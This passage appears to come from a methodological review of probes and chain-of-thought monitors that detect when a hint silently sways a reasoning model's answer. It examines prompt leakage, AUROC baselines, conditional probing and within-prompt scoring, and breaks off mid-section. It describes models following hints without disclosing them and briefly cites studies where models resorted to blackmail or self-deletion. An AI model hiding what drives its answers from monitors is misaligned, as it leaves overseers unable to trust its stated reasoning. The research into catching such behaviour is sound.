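Mirtaheri and Belkin made a similar comparison for hint influence, but only at the start and end of the reasoning. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, AQuA and ARC-Challenge. They used 800 training questions and 200 separate test questions from ARC-Challenge, and 3,200 and 800 from each of the other datasets.

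Their main probe was a recursive feature machine, which can pick up nonlinear patterns that a linear probe cannot. It predicts an activation vector's label from the labels of similar vectors in the training data, and repeatedly adjusts which directions count most towards similarity. It beat a linear probe in most combinations of model, dataset and hint type, with the clearest advantage before generation. A linear prompt-only baseline would therefore have understated how much the prompt could predict.

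The published results come from two tasks with different negative classes:

| Detector | Positive class | Negative class | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe before generation | Motivated | Aligned or resistant | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 |
| Probe before generation | Motivated | Aligned | About equal to GPT-5-nano with the full trace |
| Probe after generation | Motivated | Aligned | Well above GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, slightly above for Llama |

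The range of 0.65 to 0.82 can't serve as the prompt-only baseline for the probes in the last row, because it comes from a different task. The early probe predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option. In the other two rows, Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only responses that ended in the hinted option. That selection depends on the final answer, so nobody could use an early probe for exactly the task in those rows before generation.

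The comparison with GPT-5-nano is also uneven, because each probe was trained on many labelled responses for its own combination of model, dataset and hint type, while the monitor was trained on none. The overall rate of motivated responses within a combination doesn't affect AUROC, but differences in that rate between kinds of question do. A probe trained on MMLU could learn, for example, that a model often defers to an expert on law but rarely on arithmetic, or that it rarely chooses option D on its own, whereas GPT-5-nano would have to infer such patterns without labelled examples.

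Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from the labels they were trained on rather than from their access to activations. A fairer test would train a text classifier on the same labelled responses, once with the chain of thought and once without it. The run without it would also provide a prompt-only baseline for the text classifier.

The late probes' advantage over the early ones is harder to attribute to training, since both had the same labels. But because the prompt-only ceiling is 1.0, that advantage could still come from information in the prompt.

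### The OLMo probes

The blog post *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* reports scores from before and after reasoning for the same label. It uses Young's prompts and responses for two open-weight reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The author ran each prompt and recorded response through the model again and saved the activations at every layer. The author then used a logistic regression at each layer to predict whether the hint had changed the answer.

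The main results are for the 32B model on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The author trained on about 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, which gave 264 test responses, or 44 for each of six hint types.

| Position of the activations | Best AUROC across layers |
| --- | --- |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.849 |
| Last token of the reasoning | 0.945 |
| Last token of the final answer | 0.950 |

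All three figures may be slightly too high, because each comes from the best of 64 layers, chosen using the test questions. Still, the prompt alone gives an AUROC of 0.849, which is 0.349 above chance, and including the reasoning adds only another 0.096.

Even that increase may have little to do with how the model reasoned. The negatives here include responses in which the model kept an answer other than the hinted one. By the end of the reasoning, the model has usually settled on an answer, so a probe could do well by detecting whether this answer matches the hint. That information comes from the response, but comparing the final answer with the hint would provide it without a probe. Mirtaheri and Belkin's late probes had a harder task because every response ended in the hinted option.

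### Why pooling hint types may raise the score

The OLMo test set mixes hints of very different strength. The hint influenced the model in 11.4% of responses when it only moved the suggested option to first place, and in 81.8% when it gave an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the key. By the ceiling formula, applied to all six rates, a classifier that recognised only the type of hint would reach an AUROC of about 0.75.

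Separate probes, each trained and tested on one hint type, had a mean AUROC of 0.845 at the end of the reasoning, compared with 0.945 for the pooled probe. The pooled probe may score higher because it benefits from differences between hint types. AUROC compares pairs of positive and negative responses, and only about 13% of the pooled probe's pairs share a hint type. In the rest, the probe can gain an advantage just by recognising which hint the prompt contained.

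The other explanation is that the separate probes had less training data, about 158 responses each instead of roughly 950, with 5,120 activation values per response. That could lower their scores even if hint type gave the pooled probe no advantage. The author could test this by computing the pooled probe's AUROC only over pairs that share a hint type. A result near 0.945 would suggest that the separate probes scored lower because they had less data, while a result near 0.845 would suggest that the pooled probe relied on hint type.

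Hint type also inflates the score of 0.849 at the end of the prompt. A probe there can easily identify the hint type, and this alone could raise its score to 0.75.

### Testing a probe at the other position

The author next took probes trained at one position and tested them at the other, using layer 36:

| Trained on activations from | Tested at end of prompt | Tested at end of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
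| End of prompt | 0.749 | 0.563 |
| End of reasoning | 0.557 | 0.938 |

Both transfer scores are close to chance. The author concludes that the model develops a "qualitatively different influence representation" during reasoning rather than carrying forward its early representation of susceptibility.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. A linear probe scores activations along one fixed direction, but a model can store the same information along different directions at different tokens. If the model represented "this is a hard question" one way at the end of the prompt and another way at the end of the reasoning, the probe would fail to transfer even though the information was the same. Layer 36 is also a poor choice for the prompt, since the probe scored 0.749 there, compared with 0.849 at the best layer.

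Testing the late probe at the end of the prompt amounts to a deletion test, because the activations there contain nothing from the response. The score falls from 0.938 to 0.557, but this is not strong evidence that the probe relies on the response, because it was never trained on activations from the end of a prompt. A new probe trained at that position and layer scores 0.749, so the deletion test misses most of what the prompt can predict.

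### The missing control for difficulty

The author notes that the 0.849 may partly reflect question difficulty. Hints may influence responses to hard questions more easily, and the activations may reveal which questions are hard. To test this, he or she planned to train a probe on activations from the same questions without hints and use it to predict which hinted responses would be influenced. A score close to the original probe's would point to difficulty, while a score near chance would suggest that the signal is specific to the hint. The author had not run this control when the post was published.

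Anyone who runs it should compare the two probes within each hint type. An unhinted prompt doesn't show which of the six hints the model will get, so pooling the hint types would put the unhinted probe at a disadvantage even if difficulty explained all the differences between questions.

The control would help explain why the prompt predicts influence, but it wouldn't affect the case for leakage, because difficulty and susceptibility to a particular hint are both available before the response begins.

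### How far to trust the OLMo figures

The author calls the write-up "extremely rushed" and warns that Claude, which helped write it, tends to misinterpret or overstate results. Some of the numbers also conflict. The post reports 174 influenced test responses for GPQA, but 48.9% of 264 is 129. It also reports 86 influenced responses for the answer-key hint, although there are only 44 test responses for each type of hint.

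The post may have combined two datasets by mistake. Its influence rates imply that the answer-key hint changed the answer in 36 GPQA responses and 50 MMLU responses, and the total of 86 matches the count in the post. The counts for the claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, 13 and 2, also add up to the post's count of 15. These counts belong to a separate analysis of whether the model acknowledged the hint, so the error may not affect the results for the different positions.

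The influence probe's reported accuracies also conflict. The author reports an overall accuracy of about 87% on GPQA at the end of the reasoning, compared with about 75% for Claude 3 Haiku as a monitor. But the probe's accuracy was about 63% on uninfluenced responses, 93% on influenced responses that acknowledged the hint and 88% on influenced responses that didn't. With 48.9% of responses influenced, those figures give about 77% overall. The figures for the different positions are plausible, but they need to be replicated before anyone relies on the exact gap between 0.849 and 0.945.

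### Estimating the question's share by subtraction

Research on hallucinations has a similar problem. Researchers train probes to predict, before a model answers a factual question, whether the answer will be wrong. They often take a high score as a sign that the model represents what it does and doesn't know. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that much of the score comes from the question itself.

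The ParaRel dataset has questions such as "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?", for which it accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that gives one of those answers is marked wrong. A classifier can learn that answers to field-of-work questions are often marked wrong, and do well without any information about what the model knows. Question format can have a similar effect, because a model is much more likely to guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question than to an open one.

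To estimate this contribution, Seo and colleagues gave the question to sBERT, a separate text model with only 22.7 million parameters. They trained a classifier on sBERT's output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. sBERT is large enough to represent the topic and format of a question, but they assume that it knows too few facts to share Llama's particular gaps. They then subtracted this classifier's AUROC from that of a probe on Llama's own activations:

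| ParaRel test set | Probe on Llama's activations | Classifier with the question only | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same subject domains as in training | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| New subject domains | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |

Scores are AUROC times 100, so chance is 50. On familiar domains, the question-only classifier came within about six points of the probe. On new domains, both scores fell sharply, which suggests that the probe relied heavily on the domain. The question-only classifier also scored between about 67 and 70 on five other datasets in the main comparison, though the HotpotQA scores differ between two of the paper's tables.

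The subtraction assumes that the contributions of the question and of the model's knowledge add up, but they may overlap. If Llama has learned little about a domain, the domain and Llama's internal state predict the same errors. Subtracting the question-only score then attributes all of that shared signal to the question. This overlap may be one reason the difference doubled on new domains, where the domain was less useful for predicting errors. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that a probe relies more on information about the model when question-side shortcuts are weaker.

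The same method works for hint influence, but different information counts as a shortcut. For Seo and colleagues, the information Llama has before it starts to answer is the legitimate signal that the probe should detect. For a hint detector, the model's initial preference among the options counts as prompt information because it is available before the response. An sBERT baseline would miss most of this preference, but a baseline trained on the model's own activations at the end of the prompt could pick it up.

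### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's score can badly misjudge what the representation adds. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates this with a probe that labels the part of speech of each word in a four-word sentence. The word "record" appears twice, once as a noun and once as a verb. A baseline that knows only each word's most common use gets three of the four words right, or 75%. An artificial representation that encodes only the exceptions gets one right, or 25%. Subtraction gives −50 points, even though the representation supplies the one label that the baseline gets wrong.

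Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this problem by giving the second probe both sources. If *B* is the baseline information and *R* is the representation under study, they compute

performance with [B; R] − performance with [B; 0]

where the zeros are a placeholder for the missing representation. In Hewitt's example, this gives 100% − 75% = 25 points. The probe can get the common cases from *B*, so *R* only has to supply what is missing.

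The choice of method can also change the conclusion in real models. Hewitt and colleagues probed two layers of ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using its word embeddings as the baseline. With plain subtraction, the first layer contributed 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap was half as large. Much of the information the second layer had seemed to lack was already available from the word alone.

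For a hint detector, *B* could be the activations at the end of the prompt and *R* those at the end of the response. A researcher would train one probe on *B* and another on *B* and *R* together, then compare them on new questions. With something like the OLMo data, the second probe would have 10,240 inputs and only about 950 training examples, so it might do worse than the first just because it overfits. Replacing *B* with a single prompt-only score for each response would reduce that risk. This score should come from a classifier trained on other questions, because otherwise the baseline could look too good in training.

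If the researcher measures performance by how much probability the probe assigns to the correct labels, the difference estimates how many bits of information *R* adds to *B*. When half the questions yield 90% positive labels and the other half yield 10%, the label carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the question reduces this to 0.47 bits, which is the most the response can add. If the prompt fixes the label, the response can't add any information about it.

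A conditional probe can still show a gain in that case, because the method measures only the information that a given type of probe can extract, and prompt information may become easier to decode as the model writes. On data like Mirtaheri and Belkin's, the whole gain would have to come from this effect or from limited training data. Where a prompt has both positive and negative responses, computing AUROC only within that prompt avoids the problem, because the prompt is the same for every response and can't help separate them.

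## Removing the hint and the prompt from the classifier's input

A prompt-only baseline estimates how much of a detector's score the prompt could account for. Researchers can also try to remove prompt information from the detector's input and check whether the detector still works. They can withhold the prompt, drop responses that mention the hint, delete text that restates the question, or run the response through the model again without the hint. None of these methods removes all the prompt information, and the more thorough ones may also remove the evidence the detector should use.

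### Withholding the prompt from a text classifier

The simplest step is to give a text classifier only the chain of thought, as Ivanova and colleagues did with TF-IDF. This alone does little to prevent leakage, because chains of thought usually restate the question. It also makes detection harder for a monitor, because its input no longer specifies what kind of influence to detect. One compromise is to describe the hint to the monitor, for example that a professor suggested B, but leave out the question. The monitor then has to infer the question's subject and difficulty from the response.

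### Dropping responses that mention the hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin checked their keyword filter by asking GPT-5-nano to annotate a subset of the responses. The keywords caught nearly all the mentions that GPT-5-nano found. But the researchers didn't filter responses to their consistency hint, which presents the suggested option as the model's own earlier answer, because that prompt has no named source to search for. A response that says "as I answered before, it's B" could therefore have stayed in the data.

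Keywords also have to fit the wording of the hint. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi tested a second hint, a note stating what the answer key lists, and adapted their search patterns to it. They removed four of 187 Llama responses because they referred to "the given answer", which a search for "hint" or "expert" would have missed.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) chose a judge over keyword matching because keywords also catch responses that mention the hint only in a final check, after the reasoning is complete. Their judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time. But its recall was 31% and its precision 36%, so it missed more than two thirds of the real mentions, and most of the mentions it reported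 weren't real. These three figures imply that about 16% of the annotated responses mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the annotations about 84% of the time.

Even a perfect filter can introduce prompt leakage. Suppose a dataset has two hint types, a professor's opinion and a metadata tag, with 100 influenced and 100 uninfluenced responses for each. Hint type says nothing about the label, so a classifier that uses only hint type has an AUROC of 0.50. Now suppose the model mentions the professor in 50 of the influenced responses and 10 of the uninfluenced ones, and never mentions the tag:

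| Hint type | Influenced responses left | Uninfluenced responses left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professor | 50 | 90 |
| Metadata tag | 100 | 100 |

After filtering, responses to the tag are more likely to be influenced than responses to the professor, and the same classifier reaches 0.57. Mention rates do vary between hint types. When Zaman and Srivastava drew 16 responses in which Gemma-3-4B had followed the professor hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was nearly 90%. Drawing more responses made little difference for hints in metadata. Anyone who filters by mention should therefore recompute the prompt-only baseline afterwards.

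### Deleting restatements of the question

A researcher could also delete the parts of the response that repeat the question, for example by removing sentences that share many words with it. This works best on paraphrases of the question at the start of the response. It is less effective on the rest, because the reasoning itself can reveal the subject. Reasoning about a differential diagnosis, for example, uses medical vocabulary throughout, so deleting everything that identifies the subject would delete most of the reasoning.

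Deleting words can also have effects that are hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for detecting malicious intent in prompts had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when the most predictive words were deleted. The probes depended on those words, but an AUROC below 0.10 also means that they ranked nearly every pair of malicious and benign prompts in the wrong order. One possible reason is that the deletion removed more from the malicious prompts than from the benign ones, creating a new difference between the classes.

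A researcher can check whether a deletion worked by training a classifier to identify the question's subject or source dataset from the edited responses. If the classifier succeeds, a hint detector could use the same information. Failure is weaker evidence that the deletion worked, because a better classifier might succeed.

### Why hiding prompt tokens doesn't clean a probe's input

Excluding the activations at the prompt tokens doesn't fully remove the prompt from a probe's input, because the activations at the response tokens also carry information from it. Deleting a sentence from a saved response has the same limitation unless the researcher reruns the model on the edited text, because the remaining activations were computed with the sentence in place.

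To measure how much of the hint remains, Mirtaheri and Belkin applied their keyword filter and then trained probes to identify the hinted option from the activations at the last token of the chain of thought. Every option of every question served as the hint once, so the question itself gave no clue. Accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma on every dataset and hint type, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. It was lower for Llama, but still well above chance.

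Detecting which answer the model is about to give can't explain all of the probe's success. It could work for responses that follow the hint, where the hinted option is also the final answer, but accuracy was also high for responses that ended in a different option. In those responses, the activations contained the hinted letter even though the model had neither chosen it nor identified it as a suggestion.

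They also tracked accuracy through the chain of thought in one case, Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's suggestion. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They conclude that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer. Part of the rise may come from the answer itself, since the model's answer is often the hinted letter.

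A probe on the middle tokens may still pick up prompt information despite the dip, because the hint stays in the model's context and later tokens can draw on it again. The low accuracy also applies only to predicting the hinted letter. The same activations could still encode the question's subject or how unsure the model was about the answer, which are more useful than the hinted letter for predicting susceptibility.

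Zaman and Srivastava found traces of unmentioned hints with the logit lens, a method that converts a model's intermediate activations into a ranked list of likely words. In chains of thought that never used hint words such as "Stanford" or "professor", such a word ranked in the top five at some positions, often near the word "answer", after "however" or at the start of a numbered step. Because they selected positions where this happened, the analysis doesn't show how often hint words can be recovered.

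### Text inversion

Hint recovery is a narrow case of text inversion, in which someone reconstructs earlier text from what a model computes later. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a model's probabilities for the next token often contain enough information to recover a hidden prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) combined the probabilities from several generation steps, which in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies the same problem using the activations of a model's last layer, which are closer to what a probe receives.

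A hint-detection method can seem to read the model's reasoning when it is only recovering text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes this problem in activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Much of their training consists of predicting the tokens near a given activation, so they can often answer by paraphrasing the nearby text.

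One test in that work, described in the related post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, rules out this shortcut. The researchers found about 200 Scruples prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer when the user stated a preference. They built a test set of ten prompts with the preference and ten without. With the preference, the chain of thought argued for the new answer and never mentioned the user, so paraphrasing it wouldn't help. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish the two groups. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and the result applies only to the released Qwen3 oracles. A probe trained on this task might still succeed, and could do so just by recovering the user's preference from the activations.

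An activation oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that models that describe activations in words can do well on some earlier benchmarks without receiving any activations. Running the oracle without activations is therefore a useful control. It serves as the equivalent of a prompt-only baseline when the detector is itself a language model.

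### Running the response again without the hint

A more thorough way to remove the hint is to put the finished response after a prompt without the hint, run the model on the combined text, and train the probe on the new activations. Because a transformer's activations depend only on the tokens in its context, these activations can contain information about the hint only through the words of the response.

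Angdembay and colleagues used this method on maths problems, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

1. They asked the model each problem without a hint. If the answer was correct, they kept the response as genuine.
2. If it was wrong, they asked again and added "I think the answer is X, but I'm not sure", where X was the correct answer.
3. They kept the second response as hint-induced if the model switched to X and its reasoning never referred to the hint. They searched for terms such as "hint", "suggested answer" and "the user".
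4. They ran the model over the question and the response, without the hint, and saved the activations at the token that ends the response.

A further keyword scan of the kept responses found only harmless matches, such as "we are told that" in a restatement of the problem. The final data had 185 hint-induced and 428 genuine responses for Llama, and 70 and 464 for Qwen. They compared the probes with several baselines:

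| Classifier input | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, question and response | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Activations, question only | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Text features from a separate language model | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Surface features of style | 0.626 | 0.703 |

The prompt no longer contained the hint, so the probes can't have got these scores by recovering it from there. But the prompt still contained the question, which carries information about difficulty. The genuine responses come from problems the model solved at the first attempt and the hint-induced ones from problems it failed, so no problem appears in both classes. The question alone produced scores of 0.646 and 0.664. The full probes beat the best baseline for each model by about 0.08 to 0.11, and Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty and the text explain part of the probes' scores.

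They also tested a stricter set, which kept hint-induced responses only for problems that the model failed in two further attempts without the hint. The scores rose to 0.818 for Llama and 0.837 for Qwen, which they consider consistent with cleaner labels. But problems that a model fails three times are probably harder than those it fails once, so the increase could also come from a larger difference in difficulty between the classes.

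The classes also differ because the model wrote every hint-induced response with a hint in the prompt and every genuine response without one. Deleting the hint afterwards doesn't undo its effect on the writing. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that the token "Wait", which reasoning models often use when they reconsider a step, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. A probe could use a difference like this to detect that a hint had been present, whether or not it changed the answer. To test for this, a researcher could add responses to hinted problems that the model had already solved without a hint. If the probe flagged those too, it would be detecting the presence of a hint.

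The method would help even less with data like Mirtaheri and Belkin's, where a classifier can tell motivated responses from aligned ones just by comparing the final answer with the model's own preference. Removing the hint might even make that comparison easier, because the preference would no longer be mixed with the hint.

### What a low score after removal means

Removing the hint before running a response through the model again changes the activations. With the original prompt, they would be the same apart from small numerical differences. While writing the original response, the model could draw on the hint at every token. The new activations don't contain the effects of this, which may have been the clearest internal sign that the hint was influencing the answer.

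Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the original activations, and a new probe trained on the activations without the hint has an AUROC of 0.55. The first probe may have relied on prompt information, detected real influence, or both. Removing the hint could take away either signal, so the drop doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A high score after removal is easier to interpret but supports a narrower claim. The new activations depend only on the question and the response, so any signal in them is also in that text, and a good enough text classifier could in principle find it. The score can't show that the model's internals contain information missing from its written reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues therefore limit their claims to how the model represents a completed response, which may differ from its state while generating it.

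### Moving hinted reasoning to an unhinted prompt

The same combination of unhinted question and hinted reasoning can also test whether the reasoning alone leads to the hinted answer. The researcher lets the model continue from the transplanted reasoning and records its answers, instead of training a probe.

Macar and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B on MMLU questions, using hints that attributed a wrong answer to a professor. They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. Each time, they placed the truncated text after the unhinted question and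 sampled 100 continuations.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they transplanted more sentences, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The model also didn't immediately reject the reasoning when the hint was absent. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. They think the result is better described as a genuine but biased reasoning process than as a justification invented for an answer the model had already chosen. If so, there may be no single false step for a monitor to find.

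The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. Suppose the model answers B in 20% of its unhinted responses. If a researcher takes an unhinted response that answers B and transplants it sentence by sentence, the share of B answers will start at 20% and end near 100%, because the last sentences state the answer. Many of these curves might also rise gradually. A fair test would compare hinted and unhinted chains of thought that end in the same answer. The drop in the use of "Wait" is better evidence of what the hint does, because it comes from comparing responses with and without a hint.

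Zaman and Srivastava used a similar transplant to divide a hint's effect into two parts. They first measured the probability of the hinted answer with the unhinted prompt and the reasoning the model wrote for it. They then changed either the prompt or the reasoning:

- The direct effect is the change when they add the hint to the prompt but keep the original reasoning.
- The indirect effect is the change when they keep the unhinted prompt but substitute the reasoning written with the hint.

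If the probability is 10% at first, 45% with only the hint added, and 60% with only the reasoning replaced, the direct effect is 35 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the judge had found no mention of the hint in the reasoning. For Gemma-3-4B, the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect on two datasets, while for Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on two. For metadata hints, the direct effect was generally larger. The indirect effect of those hints was negative for Qwen-3-32B, meaning the hinted reasoning made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed.

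The weak judge makes the indirect effects less certain. Based on its precision and recall, about 13% of the responses it labeled as not mentioning the hint would actually mention it, if the annotated sample was typical. A sentence such as "the professor says B" in one of these responses would put the hint back into the unhinted prompt. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on responses that contained no hint words, and the findings held, but they don't report doing the same for the direct and indirect effects.

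Transplants can also underestimate the reasoning's effect. In separate experiments on whether models would resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into chains of thought to change the outcome. Sentences written by hand or taken from other responses had little effect, while sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects. Reasoning written with a hint may be similarly out of place after an unhinted prompt, so a small indirect effect doesn't establish that the reasoning had little influence on the original answer.

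## Comparing responses to the same prompt

Comparing responses to the same prompt makes prompt information useless to a detector without deleting it. If the detector scores one response above another, the prompt can't be the reason, because both responses share it. This works well for several related tasks, but it is harder to apply to hint influence, because two responses to the same hinted prompt usually get different labels only if their final answers differ.

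Three precautions sound alike but do different things:

- A question-level split keeps all the responses to a question together, either in the training set or in the test set.
- Within-prompt balancing gives every prompt equal numbers of positive and negative responses.
- Within-prompt scoring computes AUROC only over pairs of responses to the same prompt.

### What a question-level split prevents

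Unless the data is split by question, a classifier can memorise a question in training and recognise it in the test. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) points out that the released code of HARP, an earlier hallucination detector, splits the data by response. Responses to the same question therefore appear in both the training and test sets, which can inflate the detector's score.

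Training and test data can also overlap in less obvious ways. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports such an error in earlier work on the same model. Kirin had built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random, so the training data included rows built from the same items as the test rows.

A question-level split doesn't stop a classifier from learning what certain kinds of question have in common. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, trained a classifier to predict whether two small models would solve a maths problem. The classifier's inputs were the problem's difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text and the name of the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on 17 problems that were not in its training data. That figure is imprecise with so few problems, but the classifier had neither the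 responses nor familiar questions to rely on.

Mirtaheri and Belkin split their hint data by question, as did Ivanova and colleagues, so their detectors could still have learned to recognize susceptible questions.

### Why pooled AUROC mostly compares different prompts

Researchers usually compute AUROC over all the test responses together. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with 10 positive and 10 negative responses. The 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives form a million positive-negative pairs. Each question supplies 10 × 10 = 100 of these, so only 10,000 pairs, or 1%, contain two responses to the same prompt.

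Bulut writes the pooled score as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-prompt AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-prompt AUROC

where λ is the fraction of positive-negative pairs that share a prompt. With λ at 0.01, a detector that improved from chance to perfection within prompts, and stayed the same between them, would gain only 0.005 on the pooled score.

λ is zero when each prompt has only one response, as with Mirtaheri and Belkin's greedy decoding. It is also zero for the hint tasks of Ivanova and colleagues, who have many responses per prompt but give every response to the same prompt the same label. Neither dataset contains a pair of responses that could test a detector within a prompt.

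The choice of test questions can also raise the score of a detector that recognises prompts. Sharma and colleagues trained their hallucination detector only on questions that the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, but their test set also included questions it never answered correctly. Those questions have only hallucinated responses, so when AUROC compares one of these with a correct response, the correct response always comes from a different question. A detector can rank many of these pairs correctly by recognising that a question is hard. Sharma and colleagues use pooled AUROC as their main measure, but they therefore also report AUROC within questions, where a detector that gives every response to a question the same score gets exactly 0.50.

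### Three detectors on the same data

In the earlier example, half the questions yield 90% positives and the other half 10%. Suppose some responses contain a useful marker, such as a phrase that defers to an expert. For every question, the marker appears in 80% of positive responses and 20% of negative ones.

A detector that uses only the prompt reaches the ceiling of 0.90 on the pooled score. It gives every response to the same prompt the same score, so it gets 0.50 when those responses are compared with each other.

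A detector that uses only the marker ranks a pair correctly when the positive response has the marker and the negative one doesn't, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It ranks the pair incorrectly with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the remaining 0.32 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The AUROC within each prompt is also 0.80, because the marker is equally common in positives from every prompt, and likewise in negatives.

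The best detector that uses both has to weigh them. Compared with even odds, a question from the 90% half makes a positive label nine times as likely as a negative one, while the marker multiplies the odds by four. The question is the stronger evidence, so this detector ranks every response from the 90% half above every response from the 10% half, and uses the marker only to order responses within each half:

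- In 81% of pairs, the positive comes from the 90% half and the negative from the 10% half, so the ranking is right.
- In 1% of pairs, it is the other way round, so the ranking is wrong.
- In 18% of pairs, both come from the same half. The marker decides, with an AUROC of 0.80.

The total is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.80 = 0.954. Within a prompt, only the marker can help, so the score there is 0.80.

| Detector uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-prompt AUROC | Pooled AUROC after balancing each prompt |
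| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marker only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The prompt-only detector can't distinguish between responses to the same prompt, yet its pooled score is higher than the marker-only detector's.

Subtracting the prompt-only AUROC from the combined detector's is also misleading, because it understates how much the response adds. The marker determines the order in only 18% of pairs. It raises the AUROC in those pairs by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80, but the overall gain is only 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054. Similarly, the OLMo probes' pooled AUROC rose by 0.096, from 0.849 at the end of the prompt to 0.945 at the end of the reasoning, which could correspond to a much larger improvement within prompts.

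### Balancing the labels within each prompt

If every prompt has as many positives as negatives, recognising the prompt no longer helps, even on the pooled score. A prompt-only classifier also can't exceed a g-mean² of 0.25, which random guessing can reach.

Ivanova and colleagues balanced two of their tasks this way. In the first, a detector receives the beginning of a Qwen3-32B chain of thought and predicts whether the model will stop thinking within the next 100 tokens. They sampled 50 continuations of each beginning and labeled the beginning positive if the reasoning ended after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 of them, and negative if the reasoning ran past 200 tokens in at least 45.

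Longer beginnings are more likely to be near the end, so the labels are also balanced within each 500-token band of length. For any prompt, the numbers of positives and negatives in the test set differ by at most one. All the probes still had an AUROC above 0.90, even when their training data contained no maths and the test consisted of maths puzzles. Neither the puzzle nor the length plausibly explains scores that high.

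In the other task, Gemma 3 27B receives a puzzle and a command it can use to delete itself if it gets frustrated, and the user keeps telling it that its answer is wrong. The detector predicts whether the next reply will contain the command. Self-deletion tends to happen late, so Ivanova and colleagues paired each positive conversation with a negative one that had the same number of model turns, and they also matched the length of the last reply. Here too, the counts for each prompt differ by at most one.

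A difference of one between positive and negative counts matters more when each prompt supplies few examples. The self-deletion test set has 100 conversations from 27 puzzles, an average of fewer than four per puzzle. If half the puzzles had two positives and one negative, and the other half had the reverse, the data would satisfy the rule, but a detector could score 0.67 just by recognising the puzzles. The actual counts may be more even, but a prompt-only baseline would show whether puzzle recognition inflates the score.

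Ivanova and colleagues balanced only the validation and test sets, so their detectors could still learn in training which puzzles tend to lead to self-deletion. Learning this would lower their scores on a balanced test, as the last column of the table shows for the combined detector. In half of the pairs, both responses come from the same half of the questions, so the detector ranks them by the marker, which contributes 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. In another quarter, the detector ranks the pair correctly because of the question, which adds 0.25. In the last quarter, the question leads it to the wrong ranking, which adds nothing. The detector therefore scores 0.65 overall, but still 0.80 within prompts. A detector can thus get a low pooled score on balanced data even if it has found a real signal in the response, because it gives too much weight to the prompt.

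Balancing also discards data. If a prompt has 45 positive responses and 5 negative ones, a researcher can keep only 5 of each. Within-prompt scoring can use all 50 responses, which form 225 positive-negative pairs instead of 25.

### A probe that worked only between problems

Bulut shows how much a score can change. An earlier paper reported that a probe could predict from the first few tokens of a response whether the model would get a maths problem right, with an AUROC of 0.84. Its data had one response per problem. Bulut rebuilt the experiment with public data that had 256 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 problems.

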